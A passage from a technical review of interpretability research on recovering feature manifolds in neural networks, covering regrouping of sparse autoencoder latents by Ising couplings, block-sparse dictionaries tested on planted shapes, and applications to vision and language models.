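In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) checked whether clusters of this kind match variables that GPT-2 Small is known to use, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. They replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value from another input, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a single subspace. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

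Subspaces from clustered latents scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces. Huang and Hahn's own method, which divides the activation space directly without a dictionary, scored 0.71.

Each average combines three versions of the score. On the plain effects, the clusters did about as well as the new method (0.68 against 0.69). When the effect was divided by the dimension of the subspace, the clusters fell to 0.42, while the new method scored 0.71. So the clusters collect the relevant information in one place, but probably because they are large.

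A cluster can also be too small. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, selected 77 latents in a Mistral 7B dictionary for their response to month names. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the 77 latents' activation on those names. Regrouping only those 12 would give a recognizable ring but leave out most of the dictionary's response to months.

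Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, grouped directions by whether they lie near a common low-dimensional subspace. In principle, this could group the four latents of a signed basis, since they all lie in one plane, whereas cosine clustering separates them. Levinson was looking for simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives) whose corners represent hidden states and whose interior points represent mixtures of those states. On a small network trained on data from five known hidden processes, the method recovered all five, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.61.

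In Gemma 2 9B, the method produced 13 candidate groups of 4 to 26 latents. As a control, Levinson divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes, and three of these passed the same geometric screen, so a simplex-like shape is weak evidence on its own. Levinson then tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next token better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two samples. According to the reported numbers, none of the random groups passed, although a caption in the paper mentions one that did.

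### Grouping by firing pattern

Decoder similarity shows whether two latents push the activation in similar directions, but not whether they are active on the same tokens, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out for a different task, matching latents between layers. Bhalla and colleagues started from the firing. They reduced each latent to a switch, with $s_i = +1$ if latent $i$ fires on an input and $-1$ if it doesn't, and fitted an Ising model to the switches. Physicists devised this model for magnets, in which each atom points up or down and influences the others. It gives every pattern of switches a probability:

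$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be in the same state, and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. Its advantage over ordinary correlation is that it is zero exactly when the two latents are independent given the states of all the others. For example, latents for "Monday" and "invoice" may be correlated only because both tend to fire in business emails. If another latent responds to business emails, the couplings to that latent can account for the correlation, and the coupling between the first two can be about zero.

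The couplings still can't distinguish a manifold from two separate features that occur together, such as the day and the time of day. The planted benchmark doesn't test this, because its shapes appear almost independently of one another.

Fitting the model exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible patterns, and 512 latents have $2^{512}$ of them. Bhalla and colleagues used the pseudo-likelihood instead, which predicts each latent from all the others:

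$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{the others}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2(h_i + \sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j)\big)}$$

The fit adjusts $J$ and $h$ to make the observed states as probable as possible under all these predictions together. A penalty keeps the couplings from fitting noise.

Bhalla and colleagues then grouped the latents by their couplings using the Louvain algorithm, which treats latents as points in a network and moves them between groups to put more of the total connection strength inside groups than would be expected by chance. They gave it the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, so that it groups latents that exclude one another as well as latents that fire together. They ran a principal component analysis on the activations in each group and accepted the group if the variance dropped sharply after the first few components (a spectral gap), which suggests that the group describes something low-dimensional.

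### Four latents on one circle

The following example uses invented numbers. Four latents tile a circle, each firing on its own quarter, and the circle is present on about one input in twelve. Among some 12,000 inputs, no latent fires on 11,000, each latent fires alone on 250, and each of the six pairs fires together on just one, through encoder errors. If the latents were independent, each pair would fire together on about 6 inputs. In this symmetric case the coupling follows from the counts:

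$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{(\text{both})\,(\text{neither})}{(\text{only } i)\,(\text{only } j)} = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1 \times 11{,}000}{250 \times 250} \approx -0.43$$

All six couplings have this value, and each field is about −3.2.

Bhalla and colleagues summarize the signs in a group $G$ with the signed cohesion, the mean sign over all pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

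Here all six signs are negative, so $\rho = -6/6 = -1$. By their definition, a group captures a manifold if it has about as many latents as the embedding dimension and $\rho$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. A much larger group shatters the manifold if $\rho$ is at most $-\tau$, and dilutes it if $\rho$ is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. They do not specify a value for $\tau$. The table applies the formula to dictionaries from earlier examples.

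| Latents | Signs of the couplings | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 that together rebuild a cone (capture) | 3 positive | 1 |
| 4 in a signed basis on a circle | 4 positive, 2 negative | 0.33 |
| 4 on separate quarters of a circle (the shattering pattern) | 6 negative | −1 |
| 2 opposite latents on a centered segment | 1 negative | −1 |
| many overlapping latents (dilution) | positive within a region, negative between regions | intermediate |

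A signed basis is the best a sparse autoencoder can do on a circle without a shift, yet it has a cohesion of only 0.33 because opposite latents never fire together. If $\tau$ is above 0.33, the signs for this basis look like those of dilution. On a centered segment, a signed basis has the same cohesion as shattering. The signs are therefore a good guide to whether latents overlap but not to whether a dictionary has found a compact description.

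The spectral-gap check can fail in a similar way. If 12 latents tile a circle with no overlap and similar activations, 11 of the 12 components have about the same variance. Variance doesn't drop after the second component, so the check would reject this shattered circle. Overlapping latents with smooth activation profiles are more likely to pass.

### Rare manifolds

Mutual exclusion is easy to detect in the benchmark because every shape is common. In a million samples, two independent latents that each fire on one input in 48 would fire together about 430 times. If they never do, the coupling is clearly negative.

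Most variables in text are much rarer. Suppose that one token in 2,000 names a day and that seven latents divide these tokens equally, each firing on one token in 14,000. If the latents were independent, any given pair would fire together on one token in 196 million. Even a billion tokens would contain only about five such coincidences, so seeing none would be modest evidence that the two latents exclude each other. Overlapping latents are much easier to notice, because a few hundred joint firings are far more than chance predicts. In a language model, the method should therefore find diluted groups more readily than shattered ones, unless the researcher selects texts in which the variable is common. Bhalla and colleagues make neither calculation and say the reverse, that captured and shattered manifolds give well-defined groups and diluted ones do not.

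### Which measure separates the groups?

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to measure how closely two latents are related:

- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions
- the probability that one fires given that the other does (conditional co-activation)
- the Pearson correlation of their activations
- their pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they fire together with how often they would by chance
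- the Ising coupling.

They took three concepts in Llama 3.1 8B (colors, days and temperature), used the labels to select the three most important latents for each, and plotted the similarity of every pair. A good measure should show three blocks of related latents. The Ising couplings and the conditional co-activation gave the clearest blocks. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation did not recover them.

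This is a small test. Nine latents make 36 pairs, only nine of which join latents of the same concept, and the methods are compared using plots. Conditional co-activation needs only counts and did about as well as the Ising model, so the test doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra effort. The success of conditional co-activation also suggests that the three latents for each concept often fire together, since latents that exclude one another would have a conditional co-activation near zero.

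The selection may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the researchers chose the latents with the same greedy procedure they used to score capture, each new latent was chosen to explain what the previous ones left over, which favors latents pointing in different directions. Clustering by direction follows a chain of close neighbors, and three latents chosen this way may leave out most of the chain.

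The same experiment compared several ways to display a known group. Projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions gave the clearest picture of the days and the colors. Decoding from the activations of the group's latents, as Engels and colleagues did, was less faithful. So a group's decoder directions can span the right subspace even if its latents' activations describe the shape poorly.

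### Recovery on planted and real data

On the 48 planted shapes, the couplings formed clean blocks at budgets of about 8 to 16 active latents. The blocks were weak at lower budgets and broke into fragments at higher ones. Bhalla and colleagues show that decoding from the recovered groups reproduces the shape of all eight manifold types without labels. The evidence is again visual. Because the correct groups are known, a score for how many latents were grouped correctly would allow a comparison with clustering by direction on the same data.

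They then applied the method to a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama with 32,768 latents. It found separate groups for temperature, colors and political bias, three of the nine concepts they had studied with labeled text. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which responds to how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific writing. There is no known right answer to check this group against, so it is a hypothesis. Further experiments could test it, for example by moving activations along the supposed manifold and checking whether the model's wording becomes more or less certain.

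Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Their main concern is that some latents respond to several unrelated things, which makes it less clear which latents fire together. A grouping also can't be better than the tiling it starts from, and a latent that several manifolds share doesn't belong in any one group. Goodfire, where the work was done, doubts that processing a finished dictionary is the most efficient way to find manifolds and says it is developing architectures designed to find them.

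## Do dictionaries built from blocks recover the manifold whole?

Regrouping latents after training can only use the latents that the autoencoder happened to learn. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Thomas Fel and colleagues at Goodfire instead fixed the groups before training and made the autoencoder switch each group on or off as a unit. On 128 planted shapes, one group of directions reconstructed almost all of a shape's contribution on average. Two researchers at Columbia University then ran nearly the same test and got lower scores, with some shapes split between two groups.

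### Groups of directions

A block-sparse dictionary consists of blocks of $b$ directions. For each block, the encoder computes $b$ numbers, which can be negative. The sparsity rule decides which blocks stay active using only the Euclidean norm of each block's numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). If a block stays active, all $b$ of its numbers go to the decoder. The rule therefore limits how many blocks are active, but not where a point can lie within a block.

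Suppose the two directions of a block are the axes of a circle's plane. The block's numbers are 0.5 and 0.866 at 60° on the circle, and 0.996 and 0.087 at 5°, so its length is 1 at both points. In a TopK autoencoder with separate latents, a latent from another shape can easily displace one with a score of only 0.087. In a block, the small number stays active because the large one keeps the block's length at 1.

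Blocks also remove the incentive that an L1 penalty creates to tile a circle. With only two directions, a block's code has length exactly 1 at every angle, whereas the summed activations of separate latents approach 1 only as more latents are added. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the L1 incentive also exists on hollow spheres of any dimension, where adding a direction to a complete set of axes lowers the L1 loss, provided that the penalty is not too strong and each input gets its best possible activations. The proof does not cover TopK.

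### Where the penalty comes from

Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from a simple model of the data. Each factor, meaning a planted shape or a concept, has its own $b$-dimensional subspace with perpendicular axes $D_g$ and is present with probability $q$, independently of the others. Its coordinates $z_g$ are uniformly distributed in a ball of volume $V$ when it is present and are all zero otherwise. The activation vector is the sum of $z_g D_g$ over all factors, plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

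We now look for the most probable coordinates given $x$. By Bayes' rule, this means minimising the sum of two terms, one for the noise and one for the prior. The noise term is $\lVert x - zD\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. In the prior term, an absent factor contributes $-\log(1-q)$, and a present one contributes $-\log(q/V)$ wherever its point lies in the ball. Switching a block on therefore has a fixed cost. After multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$, the problem is

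$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - zD\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\frac{(1-q)\,V}{q}$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}$ is the number of blocks that are not zero. For a circle of radius 1 that is present on one input in 32, $V$ is the area of the disc, 3.14, and $\lambda$ is about $4.6\,\sigma^2$.

This value depends on the unit of length, because the calculation compares a probability for the absent factor with a probability density for the present one. If we measured the same activations in a unit ten times smaller, $V$ would be 100 times larger and $\lambda$ would be $9.2\,\sigma^2$. The derivation supports the form of the penalty but does not fix its strength, so in practice the researcher chooses the strength or the budget.

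The penalty must also ignore rotations within a block. We can rotate the axes of a block by any rotation $Q$ and rotate the coordinates to match, and the contribution does not change:

$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^T)(Q D_g)$$

The point at 45° on a unit circle has coordinates (0.707, 0.707) with one choice of axes and (1, 0) when the axes are turned by 45°. The sum of the coordinates falls from 1.41 to 1 and the number of nonzero coordinates falls from two to one, although the point is the same. A penalty on either quantity would favor particular axes, but a circle has no preferred axes. Rotation can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length, so a penalty that rotation doesn't change can depend only on the vector's length.

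A single coordinate within a block therefore has no meaning of its own. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues use the length of its code as the strength of the concept. They then run a principal component analysis on the block's contributions and use the components as coordinates for a point's position on the concept.

### Three versions

Finding the exact minimum is not feasible for large dictionaries, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations, all of which decode with $\hat{x} = zD$.

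| Version | Code | How a block switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | $z = \Pi_k(xW + b_e)$ | it is not among the $k$ longest |
| Grassmannian | $z = \Pi_k(\gamma\, x D^T)$ | it is not among the $k$ longest |
| Group Lasso | $z = \mathrm{sh}_\theta(xW + b_e)$ | its length is below a learned threshold $\theta_g$ |

The operation $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest codes and sets the others to zero. In the Vanilla version, the encoder $W$ and the decoder $D$ are separate. The Grassmannian version reuses the decoder as its encoder and keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and of length 1. A single learned number $\gamma$ corrects the overall scale.

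The Group Lasso version shortens every block's code by the threshold:

$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(z)_g = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\lVert z_g\rVert},\ 0\right) z_g$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the code (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and becomes (0.3, 0.4), while (0.3, 0.2) has length 0.36 and becomes zero. Shortening a code doesn't change its direction within the block, so the angle on a circle is preserved. Training adds a penalty on the sum of the block lengths, which Fel and colleagues apply only while more blocks are active than they want.

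### The planted test

The test data follow the additive recipe of Bhalla and colleagues, but with 128 factors in superposition. Half are segments, and the other half are circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Four factors are active on each input, with no noise.

Fel and colleagues trained each method on 300,000 samples and scored it on another 100,000. For each factor, they found the block whose firing best predicts when the factor is present. They decoded from that block alone and computed $R^2$ against the factor's true contribution, as in the earlier benchmark. They then averaged the scores over factors. For an ordinary TopK autoencoder, in place of a block, they used as many of its best-fitting latents as the factor has embedding dimensions.

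They also tested two rival methods for language models, SMixAE (Francel, 2026) and a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses MFA to describe activations as a collection of Gaussian clouds, each with its own few directions of variation.

| Method | Mean $R^2$ as published | Mean $R^2$ after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the active subspaces | 0.99 | |
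| The three block versions | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The TopK score of 0.53 is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on whether the autoencoder allowed negative activations. If it did not, even a perfect signed basis for every shape would score only about 0.5 under this scoring rule, so 0.53 would be weak evidence of whether the autoencoder tiled the shapes. But the appendix describes the baseline as the Vanilla version with blocks of one direction, which allows negative activations. In that case, two latents could capture a whole circle, and 0.53 is a real failure. The plots of the recovered shapes also suggest a failure, since they show scattered slivers.

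### Why SMixAE and MFA failed

SMixAE already selects groups by their length, but it passes the activations through a rectifier, which suppresses negative values. In the extreme case, a strictly non-negative block with two perpendicular directions reaches only a quarter of the plane. Both activations are zero on the opposite quarter of a circle, so the block is off although the circle is present. When several shapes are added together, other blocks then have to represent the missing part, so the circle is split across blocks. A signed code has the same length all the way round the circle, so its block fires whenever the circle is present. A non-negative block could also cover the circle with three directions 120° apart, but that is one more than the number of dimensions the circle spans.

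To repair SMixAE, Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier and chose the active groups separately for each input instead of across a whole batch. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.71 to 0.85 came from removing the rectifier.

MFA has a different problem, because it assumes that each activation comes from one cloud. SpaDE's prototypes make the same assumption and also struggle with sums. When more than one cloud could have produced an activation, MFA averages the candidates, weighting each by the probability that it alone is responsible. These weights add up to 1, so they cannot represent two clouds being present at once. Suppose that an input is the sum of (1, 0, 0, 0) from one circle and (0, 0, 1, 0) from another. An equal average of the two is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which is half of the input.

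Fel and colleagues repaired MFA by keeping the subspaces it had learned but picking several for each input and fitting them jointly. The repaired version scored 0.88, which shows that the subspaces were already usable. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because it abandons MFA's underlying assumption.

MFA's failure on planted data is hard to reconcile with its results on language models. Shafran and colleagues trained it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B and report that it often steers the models better than sparse autoencoders do. Perhaps their benchmarks do not require separating features that occur together. Language-model activations may also be less like a sum of independent shapes than the planted data is.

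### A test outside Goodfire

Goodfire's researchers designed both the benchmark recipe and the method, and Fel and colleagues generated the data from the same model they used to derive the method. The test also favors the block dictionary, because no planted shape needs more than three dimensions and Fel and colleagues report each method at its best setting from a sweep. The best Vanilla setting had 256 blocks of four directions, with four blocks active, the same as the number of active shapes.

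In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram ran a close copy of the test. The Grassmannian version, with 256 blocks of three directions and four blocks active, scored 0.77, well below the range that Fel and colleagues report. Jerpelea and Ananthram's version lacks the scale factor $\gamma$, but it is unclear whether that explains the gap.

A sparse autoencoder with the same number of parameters scored 0.36. If that score counts one latent per feature, a perfect signed basis would get roughly 0.35, so it is fairer to compare the block dictionary with latents that are grouped after training. Two methods that group latents by when they fire reached 0.60 and 0.65. When Jerpelea and Ananthram made some features tend to occur together, these scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59, while the block dictionary stayed at 0.77. This is the clearest advantage of fixing the groups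 in advance, since grouping latents by when they fire works less well when features are correlated.

They then trained ten block dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. Segments, spheres, helices and tori were almost always well recovered. Results for the other shapes varied from run to run, with a shape needing one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8. Every shape had a single block to itself in at least one run, so all of them can be recovered.

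Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent the splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse. With eight active blocks for four active shapes, no shape had a single block to itself. This resembles the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues saw in sparse autoencoders at high budgets. The loss does not increase when a spare block is used, even if two blocks do the job of one. In a real network nobody knows how many features are active, and the number surely varies between inputs, so a fixed budget will often be too high.

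When two blocks split a shape, they cover perpendicular directions of its subspace rather than different regions of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs during training. Both blocks started to specialize on the same shape at around the third pass through the data, became more similar for a while, and then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular. By then each reconstructed variation that the other missed, so there was no training pressure to remove either. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand the process.

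The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one already accepted. If two blocks are dividing a shape between them, only one can be active at a time, so each has to learn the whole shape. After enough of these conflicts, the block that was selected more often keeps the shape permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90. The method assumes that different features barely overlap, so if two related concepts in a real network shared a direction, it could suppress one of them whenever both were present.

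### Blocks of the wrong size

Real features presumably differ in dimension, but the blocks in these dictionaries are all the same size. A block that is too large for one feature can hold several. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks of three directions that explained up to three separate segments. Someone inspecting such a block would see a three-dimensional cloud and might take it for one concept. The rule of Engels and colleagues would help, since a block whose segments rarely occur together should score as a mixture.

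Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried a dictionary with 128 blocks of one direction, 38 of two and 90 of three. With the usual selection rule, the larger blocks had longer codes and took over the segments. When they divided each length by the square root of the block size, the small blocks were selected too often instead. Two other rules also failed. They calculated that the right assignment of features to blocks would give a lower loss than blocks of equal size do, but training did not reach it. Features attach to a block early in training, and moving one later would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

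If the block is too small, the feature has to split. Dalili and Mahdavi give a lower bound on the number of directions needed when a feature fills $d$ dimensions and only $k < d$ directions may be active:

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

Here $t$ is the feature's distance from the origin, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $C$ is a constant. The bound also applies to blocks, because one active block of $b$ directions is a special case of $b$ active directions. For a six-dimensional feature and one active block of three, halving the allowed error at least doubles the number of directions in the bound, and with a block of two that number quadruples.

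The bound assumes that the feature's points fill a patch of the sphere, so it does not apply to a thin curve that winds through six dimensions, like the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A block of three directions would still miss part of that curve, and a second block would have to represent the rest. The planted test does not cover this case, because none of its shapes winds through more than three dimensions.

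### Vision networks

Fel and colleagues also trained 288 dictionaries on the last layer of DINOv3, an image model from Meta. More blocks, larger blocks and more active blocks all improved the reconstruction, so they could not identify the right block size from reconstruction alone. Instead, they compared description lengths at a fixed accuracy. The description length covers which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary itself.

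To choose the accuracy, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers worked. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9.

Blocks save the most bits on recording which directions are active. Recording which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 148 bits. If the same directions were separate latents, recording which 48 of 12,288 are active would take about 449 bits. At an accuracy of 0.8, the Grassmannian version had the shortest description with blocks of two to four directions, and it beat single directions at every width and budget. For the Vanilla version, the best block size was between one and three, so in some settings blocks gave no advantage. Fel and colleagues warn that description length changes little around the best block size and that only the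 direction of the effect is reliable.

The calculation treats each block's points as a Gaussian cloud, so a circle and a filled disc with the same variance get the same number of bits for their coordinates. The result is evidence that the activations contain small subspaces, but not that the points within them form curves or surfaces.

The same dictionaries can be used to estimate how many dimensions a concept has. Fel and colleagues measured the stable rank of each block's code, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The average settled between two and four, even when the blocks had 16 directions. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, reached 60 to 66% of the block size at 16 directions for the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions, or about ten dimensions. The estimate of two to four therefore depends on the measure. Blocks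 that hold several unrelated features would raise both numbers.

The clearest result on a known variable comes from InceptionV1, whose curve neurons had prompted Olah and Batson's planted circle. Sparse autoencoders later found latents that filled most of the gaps between the neurons' orientation ranges. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian dictionary with blocks of 16 directions and showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation. One block was active at all of them and traced a closed loop.

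They split the loop into harmonics, components that go round once, twice, three times and so on as the curve makes one full turn. The first three carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. These are the ripples Olah had predicted, and they span at least six dimensions. By hand calculation, the loop's stable rank is at most 3.4, so a concept can look three-dimensional by that measure while using twice as many dimensions.

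To check that the block did not create the harmonics, Fel and colleagues fed it the first harmonic plus random noise as strong as the rest of the signal. The second and third harmonics then carried only about 0.04% each, so the harmonics must come from the network. They suggest that neurons with a 180° cycle read the second harmonic. One could equally say that the neurons produce it, since units that each respond to a narrow range of angles always trace a loop with higher harmonics.

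Other tests on vision models are less favorable to the idea of one block per concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block dictionaries on DINOv3 and CLIP and found that most features were spread over several blocks, so they had to switch off quite a few at once to see an effect. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, argue that grouping alone does not gather a concept into one block. They used labeled objects both to choose the starting directions and to guide training. Language models then judged whether the image regions that most strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning. The regions did in 93.4% of the pairs with GGF, and in 67.9% with Vanilla blocks that had the same training signal but not the same starting directions.

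The two percentages come from dictionaries with only 75 blocks, far fewer than the number of concepts in everyday photographs, so some mixing was unavoidable. The object labels help only with concepts that someone has already named, although the improvement partly carried over to categories that Chang and Krutsylo left out of the guidance.

### Language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language poorly, since its concepts may be hierarchical or depend on earlier words. Dalili and Mahdavi tried a version of the approach on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their method keeps a fixed number of groups per input and penalizes the rank of each group, so groups can have different dimensions. This is another approach to the problem that mixed block sizes failed to solve.

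In Mistral 7B, a single group contained the complete ring of months in calendar order, but eight groups responded to month names. The two strongest accounted for 67% of the response, compared with 28% in the ordinary sparse autoencoder. On GPT-2, the block dictionaries had less absorption than sparse autoencoders with the same budget, but worse reconstruction.

Bilinear autoencoders take another route, which *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* first presented in 2025 and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed further. A latent in these models responds to squares and products of the coordinates. The simplest useful example is

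$$z = (w_1\cdot x)^2 + (w_2\cdot x)^2$$

This latent is the squared length of a block's code. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the axes of a circle's plane, it equals 1 at every angle, so one latent detects the whole circle. It does not give the angle, which a researcher has to find by projecting the activation onto the latent's directions. It also has the same value at opposite points. A temperature line centred on the origin therefore needs one latent instead of two, but that latent cannot distinguish hot from cold when they are equally far from the origin.

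Dooms and colleagues trained such models on language models, including Qwen 3.5, and found that latents that combine several directions reconstruct better than latents with a single direction. Models with different assumptions about the shapes learned different dictionaries but recovered the same subspaces. Similarly, separately trained sparse autoencoders for Llama differed less in a concept's geometry than in its latents.

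A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs $xx^T$, the products of all pairs of coordinates, instead of $x$. When $x$ is a sum of features, these products include terms that mix two features. The mixed terms could be a problem because no latent that describes a single shape can reproduce them. By a hand calculation, if four shapes contribute perpendicular vectors of length 1, the mixed terms make up three quarters of the squared size of the target. They may average out over many inputs, since the positions on different shapes are independent. Training a bilinear autoencoder on the 128 planted shapes would show whether they do.
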